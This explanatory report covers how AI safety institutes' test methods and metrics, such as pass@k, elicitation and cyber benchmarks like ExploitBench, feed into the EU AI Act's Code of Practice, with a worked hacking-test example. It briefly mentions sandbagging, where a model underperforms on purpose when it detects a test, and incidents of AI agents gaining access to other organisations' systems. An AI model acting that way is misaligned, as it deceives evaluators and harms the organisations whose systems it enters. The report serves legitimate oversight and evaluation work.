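# How AI safety institutes' evaluation methods and metrics enter codes of practice

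## AI safety institutes, standards bodies and codes of practice

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods for testing them. The United Kingdom set one up in November 2023, other governments followed, and an international network now links the institutes of nine countries with an office of the European Commission. These bodies can publish test results, software, and advice on how to run a test well, but most cannot order a company to do anything.

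Governments have begun to impose duties on the companies that build AI models. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, and a code of practice finished in July 2025 explains how a company can meet that duty. Neither text contains a test that an engineer could run, so companies have to get tests from other sources, such as AI safety institutes, standards bodies, independent evaluators and their own research teams.

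### What a model evaluation is

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could help someone break into computers. A tester sets up 100 practice servers, each with a security flaw and a secret line of text hidden on it, and instructs the model to find the text. If the model returns the right line, it has broken into that server.

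The evaluation method consists of the choices a tester must make before the result can be interpreted. The tester chooses which 100 servers to use, what instructions to give the model, and whether to give it a web browser, which might let it look up a published solution. The tester also decides how long the model can work, how many attempts it gets, and who or what checks the answers. Two testers with the same model and the same servers can get quite different results if they differ on one of these choices. In particular, a model often does better with good tools, clear instructions and plenty of computing time. Evaluators adjust these things to find out what the model can do, not only what it does by default, and they call this work capability elicitation.

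A metric is the number an evaluation uses to report its result. Suppose a tester gives a model ten attempts at each of 100 servers. The model breaks into 30 servers every time, breaks into another 30 exactly once, and never breaks into the other 40. It succeeds in 330 of 1,000 attempts, so its average success rate is 33%. But its score on pass@10, the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts, is 60%, because it got into 60 of the servers at least once. The average success rate measures how reliable the model is, while pass@10 is closer to what a patient attacker could get out of it, since an attacker can usually try again.

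A threshold is the value of a metric at which someone has promised, or is obliged, to act. For example, a developer might promise extra safeguards once its model can break into half the servers in a test. The same test runs could give a score of 33% on one metric, which wouldn't trigger the promise, and 60% on another, which would. If a rule sets the threshold at 50% but doesn't specify the metric or the method, the developer can therefore score above or below it depending on which ones it chooses.

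The threshold and the choice of test both depend on how much risk people are willing to accept, so no experiment can discover where the threshold should be. France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators who are short of time or access to start with the decision their work will inform and ask which results would change the next step. This advice appears among several members' contributions to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

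### What the institutes do, and what they can require

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which had "Safety" in its name until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. It tests leading models before and after release and reports its findings to ministers and allied governments. Its research includes how far models assist with cyber attacks, how well their safeguards hold, and whether people could keep control of a model that did not behave as intended. It also releases much of its testing software for free, notably Inspect, a framework for running evaluations. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect. Some of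 the UK's testing methods therefore spread through software, without anyone having to cite a document.

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Developers give it early access voluntarily, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that requiring them to do so would take legislation. Citing press reports, they write that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days.

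The American counterpart has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its reform into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) said would stay inside the agency. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name in use by 12 October 2026, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) and in a post by UK AISI. The latest change was probably due to an executive order of 29 September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the order as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", and Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported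 that it made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term in official documents. The centre's main publications on evaluation methods predate the change and carry the name CAISI.

Like UK AISI, the US centre relies largely on developers' consent. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a mandate to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, for example in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also assesses foreign systems, such as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. That model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it, so testers don't need Z.ai's permission. The lack of power to compel access matters most for unreleased models and those that a company keeps on its own servers. Reuters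 reports that the centre also has a part in the Trump administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment.

The mandate includes two further tasks that bear on codes and standards: helping NIST staff assist industry in developing voluntary standards, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Companies that want to use its methods cannot follow unpublished procedures.

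Unlike UK AISI, the EU's member of the Network is a regulator. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a provider, evaluate a model itself, require the provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The members discussing what makes a good evaluation therefore include one that can penalise a company for falling short and another, UK AISI, that needs the same company's goodwill to see an unreleased model.

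### How the Network came about

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, which a group of governments released at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Ten members launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. They were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They described themselves as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", a phrase broad enough to include the AI Office.

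The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) named four areas of work in its mission statement. Under research, members planned to study the risks and capabilities of advanced systems and share the most relevant results. Under testing, they would work towards common best practices and might run joint exercises. Guidance meant shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and inclusion meant involving countries at all levels of development. Testing and guidance matter most for the spread of evaluation methods, because one institute's result is not much use to another unless both run the test and interpret the score in the same way. The members wrote only of what they "plan" and "intend" to do, in line with their separate mandates and "as appropriate", and the statement does not oblige any member to adopt what the others agree.

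The members met again in San Diego in December 2025, alongside the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and confirmed a new name without the word "safety", the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The membership stayed the same, and the United Kingdom became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the name change to the group's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development.

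American officials emphasised CAISI's role instead. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credited CAISI with founding the Network in November 2024, when the centre still had its original name, and with hosting the San Diego meeting. It did not mention a British coordinator. It described CAISI's aims in the Network as furthering technical practices that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

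The Network continued its technical work under its new name. In February 2026 it published a list of practices its members agreed on, along with questions they had not settled. In July the members met in Seoul, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. The meeting coincided with the completion of the Network's first best practice document, which is meant mainly for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. According to the AI Security Institute, the document builds on NIST AI 800-2 and should make evaluations by different organisations easier to compare. The members plan to work next on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps.

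### Guidance, standards, codes and laws

In the example of the 100 servers, an institute might conclude from its experiments that a tester should make at least ten attempts at each server, because results from fewer attempts vary too much. That finding could appear in four kinds of document, with very different consequences for a company that makes only three attempts per server.

An institute will probably first put an evaluation method in its own guidance, or in guidance it writes with other institutes. This guidance is advisory, so a company may ignore it, and the worst consequence is that other people trust the company's results less. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", and offered instead to work with them on best practice that could later inform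 formal technical standards.

A formal standard is a document that a recognised standards body has adopted by a set procedure. The best known bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which work worldwide, and CEN and CENELEC, which work in Europe. Committees of experts draft the text, national standards organisations comment on it, and the members vote. The institute's advice might become a "shall" requirement precise enough for an auditor to check. Following a standard is normally voluntary, although a customer can write it into a contract and a legislator can refer to it in a law. In the EU, European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and the Commission then cites them in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption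 of conformity, which means the authorities start by assuming that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The institutes have moved towards work on standards only gradually. In 2024 the Network's founders wrote of "interoperable principles and best practices", and their mission statement does not contain the word "standard". When the UK and Canadian governments renewed their partnership on AI security in October 2026, they listed technical standards as an area for joint work, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

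A code of practice is a set of commitments that companies in a field agree to keep. The important one here is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code), which independent experts drafted in a process organised by the AI Office. Signing is optional. A company that signs (a Signatory) can use the Code to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, and the AI Office can hold it to its commitments. A provider that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act and must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means. The Code is therefore less fully voluntary than the institutes' guidance. For evaluations, its drafters mostly described the quality they expected rather than specifying details such as a set number of attempts, for example ten.

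A law binds every company within its scope, whether or not the company has agreed to it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the AI Act, and both generally have to act again to change its main provisions, so correcting a number in a test procedure this way would be slow. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to carry out evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and leaves the details to codes and standards.

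The ten-attempt rule first appears in a voluntary document, and the law that requires good evaluation does not contain it. How does an institute's test procedure come to matter for a company's legal compliance?

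## What the EU code takes from international approaches

Article 56(1) of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice, "taking into account international approaches". The duty falls on the AI Office, not on the companies that sign. The article does not define an international approach, and taking something into account means only considering it. The AI Office would probably meet the requirement even if its staff read everything the institutes published, discussed it with the Code's drafters and rejected all of it for good reasons.

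The closest thing to a definition of "international approaches" is in the recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the law, but recitals create no duties themselves. The European Commission's text of *Recital 110* lists the dangers that international approaches "have so far identified". They include deliberate misuse, loss of human control, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, models that copy themselves, discrimination and disinformation. These are all things to test for, but the recital contains no test methods. This is unsurprising, because the Parliament and the Council adopted the Act in June 2024, five months before the Network's launch, when the institutes had had little time to publish methods.

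Another part of the Act, Article 55(1)(a), reads as if the methods already existed. It requires evaluations to use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". These two requirements are hard to meet together, because by the time enough people have agreed on a protocol to make it standard, researchers may have found something better. The Code's drafters mostly chose the second requirement, relying on the term "state of the art" throughout the final text and including very little on standardised protocols.

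The first draft of the Code, published in November 2024, listed standards or metrics developed by AI safety institutes among the international approaches that the Code should take into account. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, noted that the draft returned to the principle of Article 56(1) several times. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* said more generally that international approaches continued to inform the drafters, along with research on AI governance and industry practice. The final text does not mention the institutes' standards or metrics. Removing the reference did not release companies from any duty, because the wording in the first draft only described how the drafters meant to work.

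### Where outside material enters the final text

The European Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, and its three chapters are available on the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, the independent experts who chaired the drafting groups, wrote the Safety and Security chapter. It applies only to the few providers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could do serious harm on a large scale, for example to public health or security.

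International approaches had the most influence on which risks a company must assess. Appendix 1.4 lists four that every Signatory must cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The drafters cite Article 56(1) and recital 110 as the basis for the list, and the first three risks follow the recital closely. The recital also mentions discrimination and privacy, but the Code includes them only as examples for a company to draw on when it looks for further risks.

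The chapter names the Network only once, in Measure 2.1, which concerns the search for further risks. When a Signatory compiles its list, it must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, or other initiatives "endorsed for this purpose by the AI Office", such as the Network. For example, if the AI Office had endorsed the Network and the Network warned that models had begun to help people carry out a new kind of bank fraud, Signatories would have to consider the warning. Measure 2.1 would not apply to a better way to score a hacking test, because it covers only the identification of risks. The chapter sets no procedure or deadline for an endorsement. The arrangement is also slightly circular, since the AI Office would be endorsing a group it belongs to.

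The code mentions formal standards in broader but weaker terms. In recital (d) of the chapter, Signatories recognise that they "may be able to rely on international standards" to the extent that these cover the chapter's provisions. The sentence is hedged twice and appears in a recital rather than a commitment. It also refers only to standards, so a company that wanted to rely on an institute's guidance would have to argue that the guidance deserves similar treatment.

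The code names an outside document in its provisions on security, meaning the protection of a model against theft. A Signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report, which describes the model, its risks and the company's precautions. Under Measure 7.3(3)(c), the report must explain how far the company's security measures align with "relevant international standards or other relevant guidance". The example given is a report on securing model weights by RAND, an American research organisation. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever copies them has the model.) A company may depart from RAND's advice, but it must still compare its measures with the standards or guidance it considers relevant. The parallel provision on evaluations, Measure 7.3(1)(e), requires a description of the tests, the scoring and the elicitation, but no comparison with outside guidance.

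Institutes' methods can still reach an evaluation indirectly. Measure 3.1 requires Signatories to gather information about each risk, through means such as literature reviews and expert interviews, and Measure 3.2 requires them to use that information when designing their tests. A competent review of the literature on AI and hacking would include work by the institutes. The glossary also lists "technical model evaluation standards, and tools" as ways a company can show that others could reproduce its results. Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, is one such tool.

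The AI Office could give institutes' methods much wider influence by issuing guidance. Under recital (i), Signatories recognise that the chapter has to be interpreted in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. Guidance that recommended a particular institute's procedure for testing cyber skills would therefore affect how everyone read the evaluation requirements, without any change to the Code. The Commission's existing guidelines, which accompany the Code, explain key concepts. Signatories could also discuss test methods in the taskforce they have set up, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently.

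### Best practice and the state of the art

The Code's glossary defines "state of the art" as a higher standard than "best practice", though most people use the terms almost interchangeably. Best practice means the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept, at a given time, as the best for assessing and reducing those risks. The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that ...".

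Under the Code's definition, guidance that an institute labels "best practice" does not qualify as such until providers accept it. The state of the art does not depend on their acceptance, so a testing method can be at the forefront of research even if every provider ignores it.

Measure 3.2 of the Code requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", so a new paper from one institute may carry more weight than a document that all the Network's members have agreed on. Agreement takes time. The Network completed its first best practice document 20 months after its launch. A company that followed every line of that document could still fall short of the Code if researchers had since found a better way to draw out a model's abilities. Following the document would be good evidence that the company had met a minimum standard, but weaker evidence that its evaluations were state-of-the-art.

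The requirement is somewhat flexible. Under recital (a), a Signatory can use a less advanced method if that method conclusively rules out the risk. For example, if a small model fails even the easiest hacking exercises with good tools and many attempts, more sophisticated testing isn't needed to conclude that it won't run a major cyber attack. The glossary's definition of "appropriate" also allows methods more innovative than the state of the art. Under Measure 10.1, a Signatory that relies on a particular method to meet the Code must record its reasons and show them to the AI Office on request. The Signatory therefore makes the first judgement about what counts as state of the art, and the AI Office can dispute it.

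### What Appendix 3 requires of a test

Appendix 3 contains the detailed rules for evaluations. They apply to the full risk assessment that a company must complete before it puts a model on the market. Lighter checks during development do not have to meet them.

Every full evaluation needs internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its results are as accurate as possible in the test setting and free from methodological errors. The glossary suggests ways to show this, such as large enough samples, measures of statistical significance, repeated runs under varied conditions, and precautions against a model having seen the test questions in training. External validity means the results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A company can support this by documenting how its test environment differs from real conditions. Reproducibility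 means other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

The list does not include construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and the Code does not separately require companies to explain why their tests measure the right thing. A multiple-choice exam about computer security could give accurate and repeatable scores while measuring mainly what a model remembers about hacking, not whether it can hack. The external validity requirement probably catches the worst cases, since an exam score would be a poor guide to a model's behaviour on a real network.

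The rules on elicitation are stricter. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a test understates the model's capabilities. They must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, including by sandbagging, which means performing worse than it could because it has detected the test. The appendix mentions more computing time, better tools, improved prompts and fine-tuning (further training for the purpose of the test). At a minimum, signatories must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study, and must match the way they expect customers to use the model.

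The appendix also covers evaluators and the resources they need. Evaluators must have technical skill and knowledge of the risk in question, which they can show by having developed a published method that is peer-reviewed or widely used. They need enough computing power, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough time, which in most cases means at least 20 business days. Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already passed an assessment or the company searched early and in earnest for a qualified evaluator and found none.

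Appendix 3 does not name a benchmark, a metric, a number of attempts or a pass mark. The drafters did set numbers for time and paperwork, such as the 20 business days and the requirement that a Model Report include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. One reason to leave the measurement open is that a named benchmark soon becomes too easy for new models, and companies might train their models to pass it. However, two companies can then both follow the appendix and report scores that nobody can compare.

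The drawback is clearest in Appendix 2.2, where benchmark scores help determine how much work a company has to do. A model can count as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one if, among other conditions, its scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are no higher. The company can then skip the external evaluation. The company chooses the benchmarks, though they have to be state of the art.

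*Article 53* of the Act, as consolidated by the European Commission, allows the Commission to adopt detailed methods of measurement and calculation for parts of a provider's technical documentation, particularly those on the computing power used in training and on energy consumption. It gives the Commission no equivalent power for tests of dangerous abilities.

### A test for cyber offence, clause by clause

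A company that has signed the Code and is about to release a new model in the EU must assess the risk of cyber offence, regardless of what any institute has published, because it is one of the four specified risks. Under Measure 2.2, the company must describe how the harm could come about. It might describe a criminal gang of four people with ordinary programming skills who use the model to break into hospital networks and demand ransoms. An institute's research on real attackers could help show that this scenario is realistic.

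Next the company gathers information under Measure 3.1. Suppose its literature review turns up an institute's experiment in which models broke into far more servers when they had a certain scanning tool. Measure 3.2 requires the company to use this information in designing the test. The company can cite the experiment to justify including the tool, and the AI Office can cite it against the company if the tool is left out.

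The company has to decide how many attempts to allow the model on each of the 100 practice servers from the earlier example. With three attempts, the model still breaks into the 30 easy servers. It breaks into another 30 only once in ten attempts, and three attempts chosen at random from those ten have a 3 in 10 chance of including the success, so the model should break into about nine of these servers. The expected score is 39%, between the two earlier scores.

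| Method | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Average success rate | 33% |
| Solved at least once in three attempts | 39% |
| Solved at least once in ten attempts | 60% |

Appendix 3 does not specify any of these methods, but its requirements give reasons to prefer the third. Internal validity requires large enough samples, and an institute's finding that results from fewer than ten attempts vary too much would be direct evidence that fewer than ten is not enough. The elicitation rule is probably more important, because the company must match the abilities of its imagined gang, and a gang that fails three times can try again. An institute's study of how scores rise with repeated attempts would help the company defend its choice of ten, or show that even ten are too few.

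For external validity, the company records how the practice servers differ from a hospital network. For instance, no security staff watch the practice servers, which makes them easier to attack, but a real network might have careless employees whom an attacker could trick. The company could use an institute's guidance on building realistic test environments as a checklist. For reproducibility, it could run the test in Inspect and give the AI Office the code and settings, so that others could repeat it. Appendix 3.3 also requires the company to test its safeguards, for example by checking whether the gang could get around the model's refusals with cleverly worded requests.

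The company then compares the score with its own threshold. Under Measure 4.1, Signatories define measurable risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do, and this company has set its tier at half of the servers. It must also allow a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation. With three attempts and a margin of ten percentage points, it arrives at 49% and can argue that the model is just below the tier, but with ten attempts the model is above the tier before any margin is added. The Code does not specify how many attempts to use, although the elicitation rule makes the three-attempt result hard to defend.

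External evaluators then run their own tests. A government institute could perhaps fill this role, since the glossary requires only that the evaluator be a person or organisation that is free from the company's control and has no financial, operational or management dependence on it. The appendix does not mention institutes here or give them priority over private evaluators.

Finally, the company writes its Model Report. It has to describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation, so the AI Office would see that it made only three attempts and could ask for more samples of the model's work. The AI Office could also use an institute's guidance as a standard, even if the company had never read it. The company is free to ignore the institutes at every step, but some of its choices would then be much harder to justify.

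### What following the Code proves

A company that does everything in the Code has not proved that it complies with the law. The Code's first objective is to guide companies in showing compliance, "while recognising that adherence to the Code does not constitute conclusive evidence". The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for showing compliance. The Commission also promises Signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance in other ways. In the example, though, the AI Office could accept that the company had tried to follow Appendix 3 and still find its cyber tests inadequate under Article 55.

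A harmonised standard has a stronger effect because a provider that follows it is presumed to conform with the Act's obligations, to the extent that the standard covers them. Article 40 contains the general rule, and Articles 53(4) and 55(2) repeat it for general-purpose models. If such a standard required ten attempts per server, a company that made ten would benefit from the presumption. A company that made ten only because an institute recommended it would have a good argument, but no presumption. Under Article 53(4), providers may rely on codes only "until a harmonised standard is published", so the Act treats codes as an interim measure.

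Some commentary confuses the legal effect of codes with that of standards. *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act* states that compliance with a code will "serve as a presumption of conformity" until standards arrive. This overstates the protection that a company gets from the Code, and therefore the legal value of any institute's method that the company used to follow it. The two are easy to confuse because they appear in the same paragraph of the Act and both help a company show compliance.

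Providers can also choose not to sign the Code. The Commission lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. An institute's published method might be especially useful to a provider that has not signed, because it needs another respected source to support its choices when it shows the Commission how it complies.

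Until the summer of 2026, the Commission could approve a code by an implementing act, a type of binding Commission decision, and give it "general validity" within the EU. This power, set out in the earlier version of the Act reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*, might have extended the Code's effect beyond the companies that signed it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, removed this power. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the relevant duties and publishes its conclusion. It can still set common rules of its own, but only if a code could not be finished in time or the AI Office finds it inadequate. Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved" code, although Article 56 no longer provides for the Commission to approve one.

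CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in July 2025 that the Code's Safety and Security chapter might indicate the norms that will shape global expectations of AI developers. If so, the Code would also influence the institutes, which might design their methods to meet its requirements for validity and strong elicitation.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That is well under half the number of technical staff at UK AISI. The Digital Omnibus added a requirement that the AI Office receive adequate resources, but this requirement is subject to the EU's normal budget procedure.

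The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) puts the number of providers at more than 30 and describes two lines of inquiry, one into the safety of the most advanced models and the other into copyright and transparency.

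On 11 September, after incidents in which AI agents had gained access to other organisations' systems, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that providers had to get their advanced models under control and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

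Requests for information come before evaluations partly because of how the Act arranges the Commission's powers. Under the European Commission's consolidated *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it has requested is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel. In both cases it must consult the AI Board first. Before it requests access to the model, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. A provider's explanation of its methods could therefore determine whether the AI Office runs its own tests.

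The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how those tests would work in practice. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that run it, including more access than the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which should make it harder for the company to learn the tests and train later models to pass them. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it has initial evidence of an infringement and there is a risk of serious damage.

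Despite these access rights, the regulation's chapter on evaluations contains no test method, metric or pass mark. The Commission's evaluators will have to choose tasks, tools and a number of attempts, just as the company in the example did. If they made ten attempts per server and got 60% where the company had reported 39%, the two sides would dispute which method better reflected the state of the art, and both would probably look for support in the institutes' publications.

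The Commission can bring in independent experts to run the tests. It can choose them through an open call, keep a standing list, hire them through public procurement or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with the provider over at least the previous 12 months, along with shared staff, ownership or resources. Such a contract does not automatically exclude an expert, but the provider can raise objections. The organisations with the most experience testing a company's models have often gained it by working with that company, so some of the best-qualified evaluators may also be the easiest to challenge.

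## The tests and metrics that national institutes have developed

Most of the institute publications that the AI Office and a company could cite in a disagreement about a cyber test come from Britain and the United States. The broadest is UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which appeared in December 2025 and draws on two years of testing. By then the institute had evaluated more than 30 models but had shared its results mainly with governments and AI companies, according to UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute has published newer results in separate posts.

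CAISI mostly publishes reports on single models, many of them Chinese. These reports have both political and technical uses. When CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". But the later reports describe their settings in enough detail for an outsider to rerun many of the public tests.

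### Question sets

The simplest kind of test is a list of questions with known answers, scored by the percentage the model gets right. One widely used set, GPQA Diamond, contains graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts answer correctly and most other people get wrong. A high score is evidence that a model can answer hard science questions, but much weaker evidence that it could guide someone through an experiment, where the hard part is often noticing what has gone wrong.

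CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) illustrates how much depends on the choice of test. The centre compared the Chinese model with several American ones, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public software tasks) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
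| PortBench (unpublished software tasks) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench (attacks on browser software) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

On GPQA Diamond, all three models score close to the maximum, and the gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 is smaller than the margin of error, so the test can no longer be used to rank those two. On the two software benchmarks, which use agent tasks instead of question sets, GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by about 6 percentage points on the public benchmark and 36 on the private one that CAISI wrote.

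One possible reason is contamination, where a model has seen the test problems or their solutions in training. Another is that PortBench measures a somewhat different skill, rewriting a program in a different programming language. The scores alone don't show which reason matters more. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. This discrepancy matters for the EU code, which lets a company choose the light-weight benchmarks that help it qualify for less testing.

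Keeping questions secret reduces contamination. NIST has begun a programme in which developers can volunteer their models for testing on unseen data, with NIST supplying the metrics and scoring (NIST, 2026). But outsiders can't inspect a secret test for mistakes. Canada's institute has proposed a compromise, according to the AI Security Institute's account of the Network's Seoul meeting. Evaluators would disclose a test's purpose and how they ran it, but withhold dangerous material, such as datasets on weapons, and the details of successful attacks on a model's safeguards.

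Question sets also take few resources to run, so they can serve as a filter. France's INESIA advises evaluators with limited resources to begin with light tests and do more thorough testing only where those tests find something. This works only if the light tests are sensitive enough to detect a dangerous model.

### Agent tasks

In an agent task, the tester gives the model a goal, a computer environment and tools, and lets it work through many steps. The 100 practice servers were a simple example. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a harder one, ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can.

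Sixteen "flags" mark how far an attack gets, from making the program crash to running any code the attacker chooses. CAISI reports the percentage of available flags a model captures across all the tasks. Because a model gets credit for partial progress, the test is useful for tracking improvement, but readers may mistake the score for a success rate.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% but never ran arbitrary code, the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. Kimi K3 would therefore exceed a limit of 30% on this benchmark if a code set one, but it would stay under a limit of one attack that ran arbitrary code.

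The same assessment scored GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's own report that month scored it at 21.4%. The difference is small, but a company with a threshold between the two scores would want to know which settings and scoring rule to use.

The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

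The institutes concluded from the single complete attack that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself, once someone has given it initial access and told it to attack. They were careful about claiming more because The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately included a route through the network. A company could use the result as evidence that the danger exists, but not to estimate how often an attack on a real hospital would succeed.

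Completing The Last Ones used to be rare. By July 2026 four closed models on public release had done it, two of them in six and seven attempts out of ten. (A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps to itself.)

Japan's institute, part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), has begun publishing similar work. On 30 October 2026 it released a note and a detailed report on how well GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, can develop attack code. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), put the new model's ability at more than twice its predecessor's. That could refer to the number of flags, complete attacks or something else, so the ratio is of little use to a code of practice unless the metric is known.

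### Repeated attempts and pass@k

The pass@10 score in the earlier example is one case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the tester has made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the usual estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no success, and subtracting it from 1 gives the share that contain at least one.

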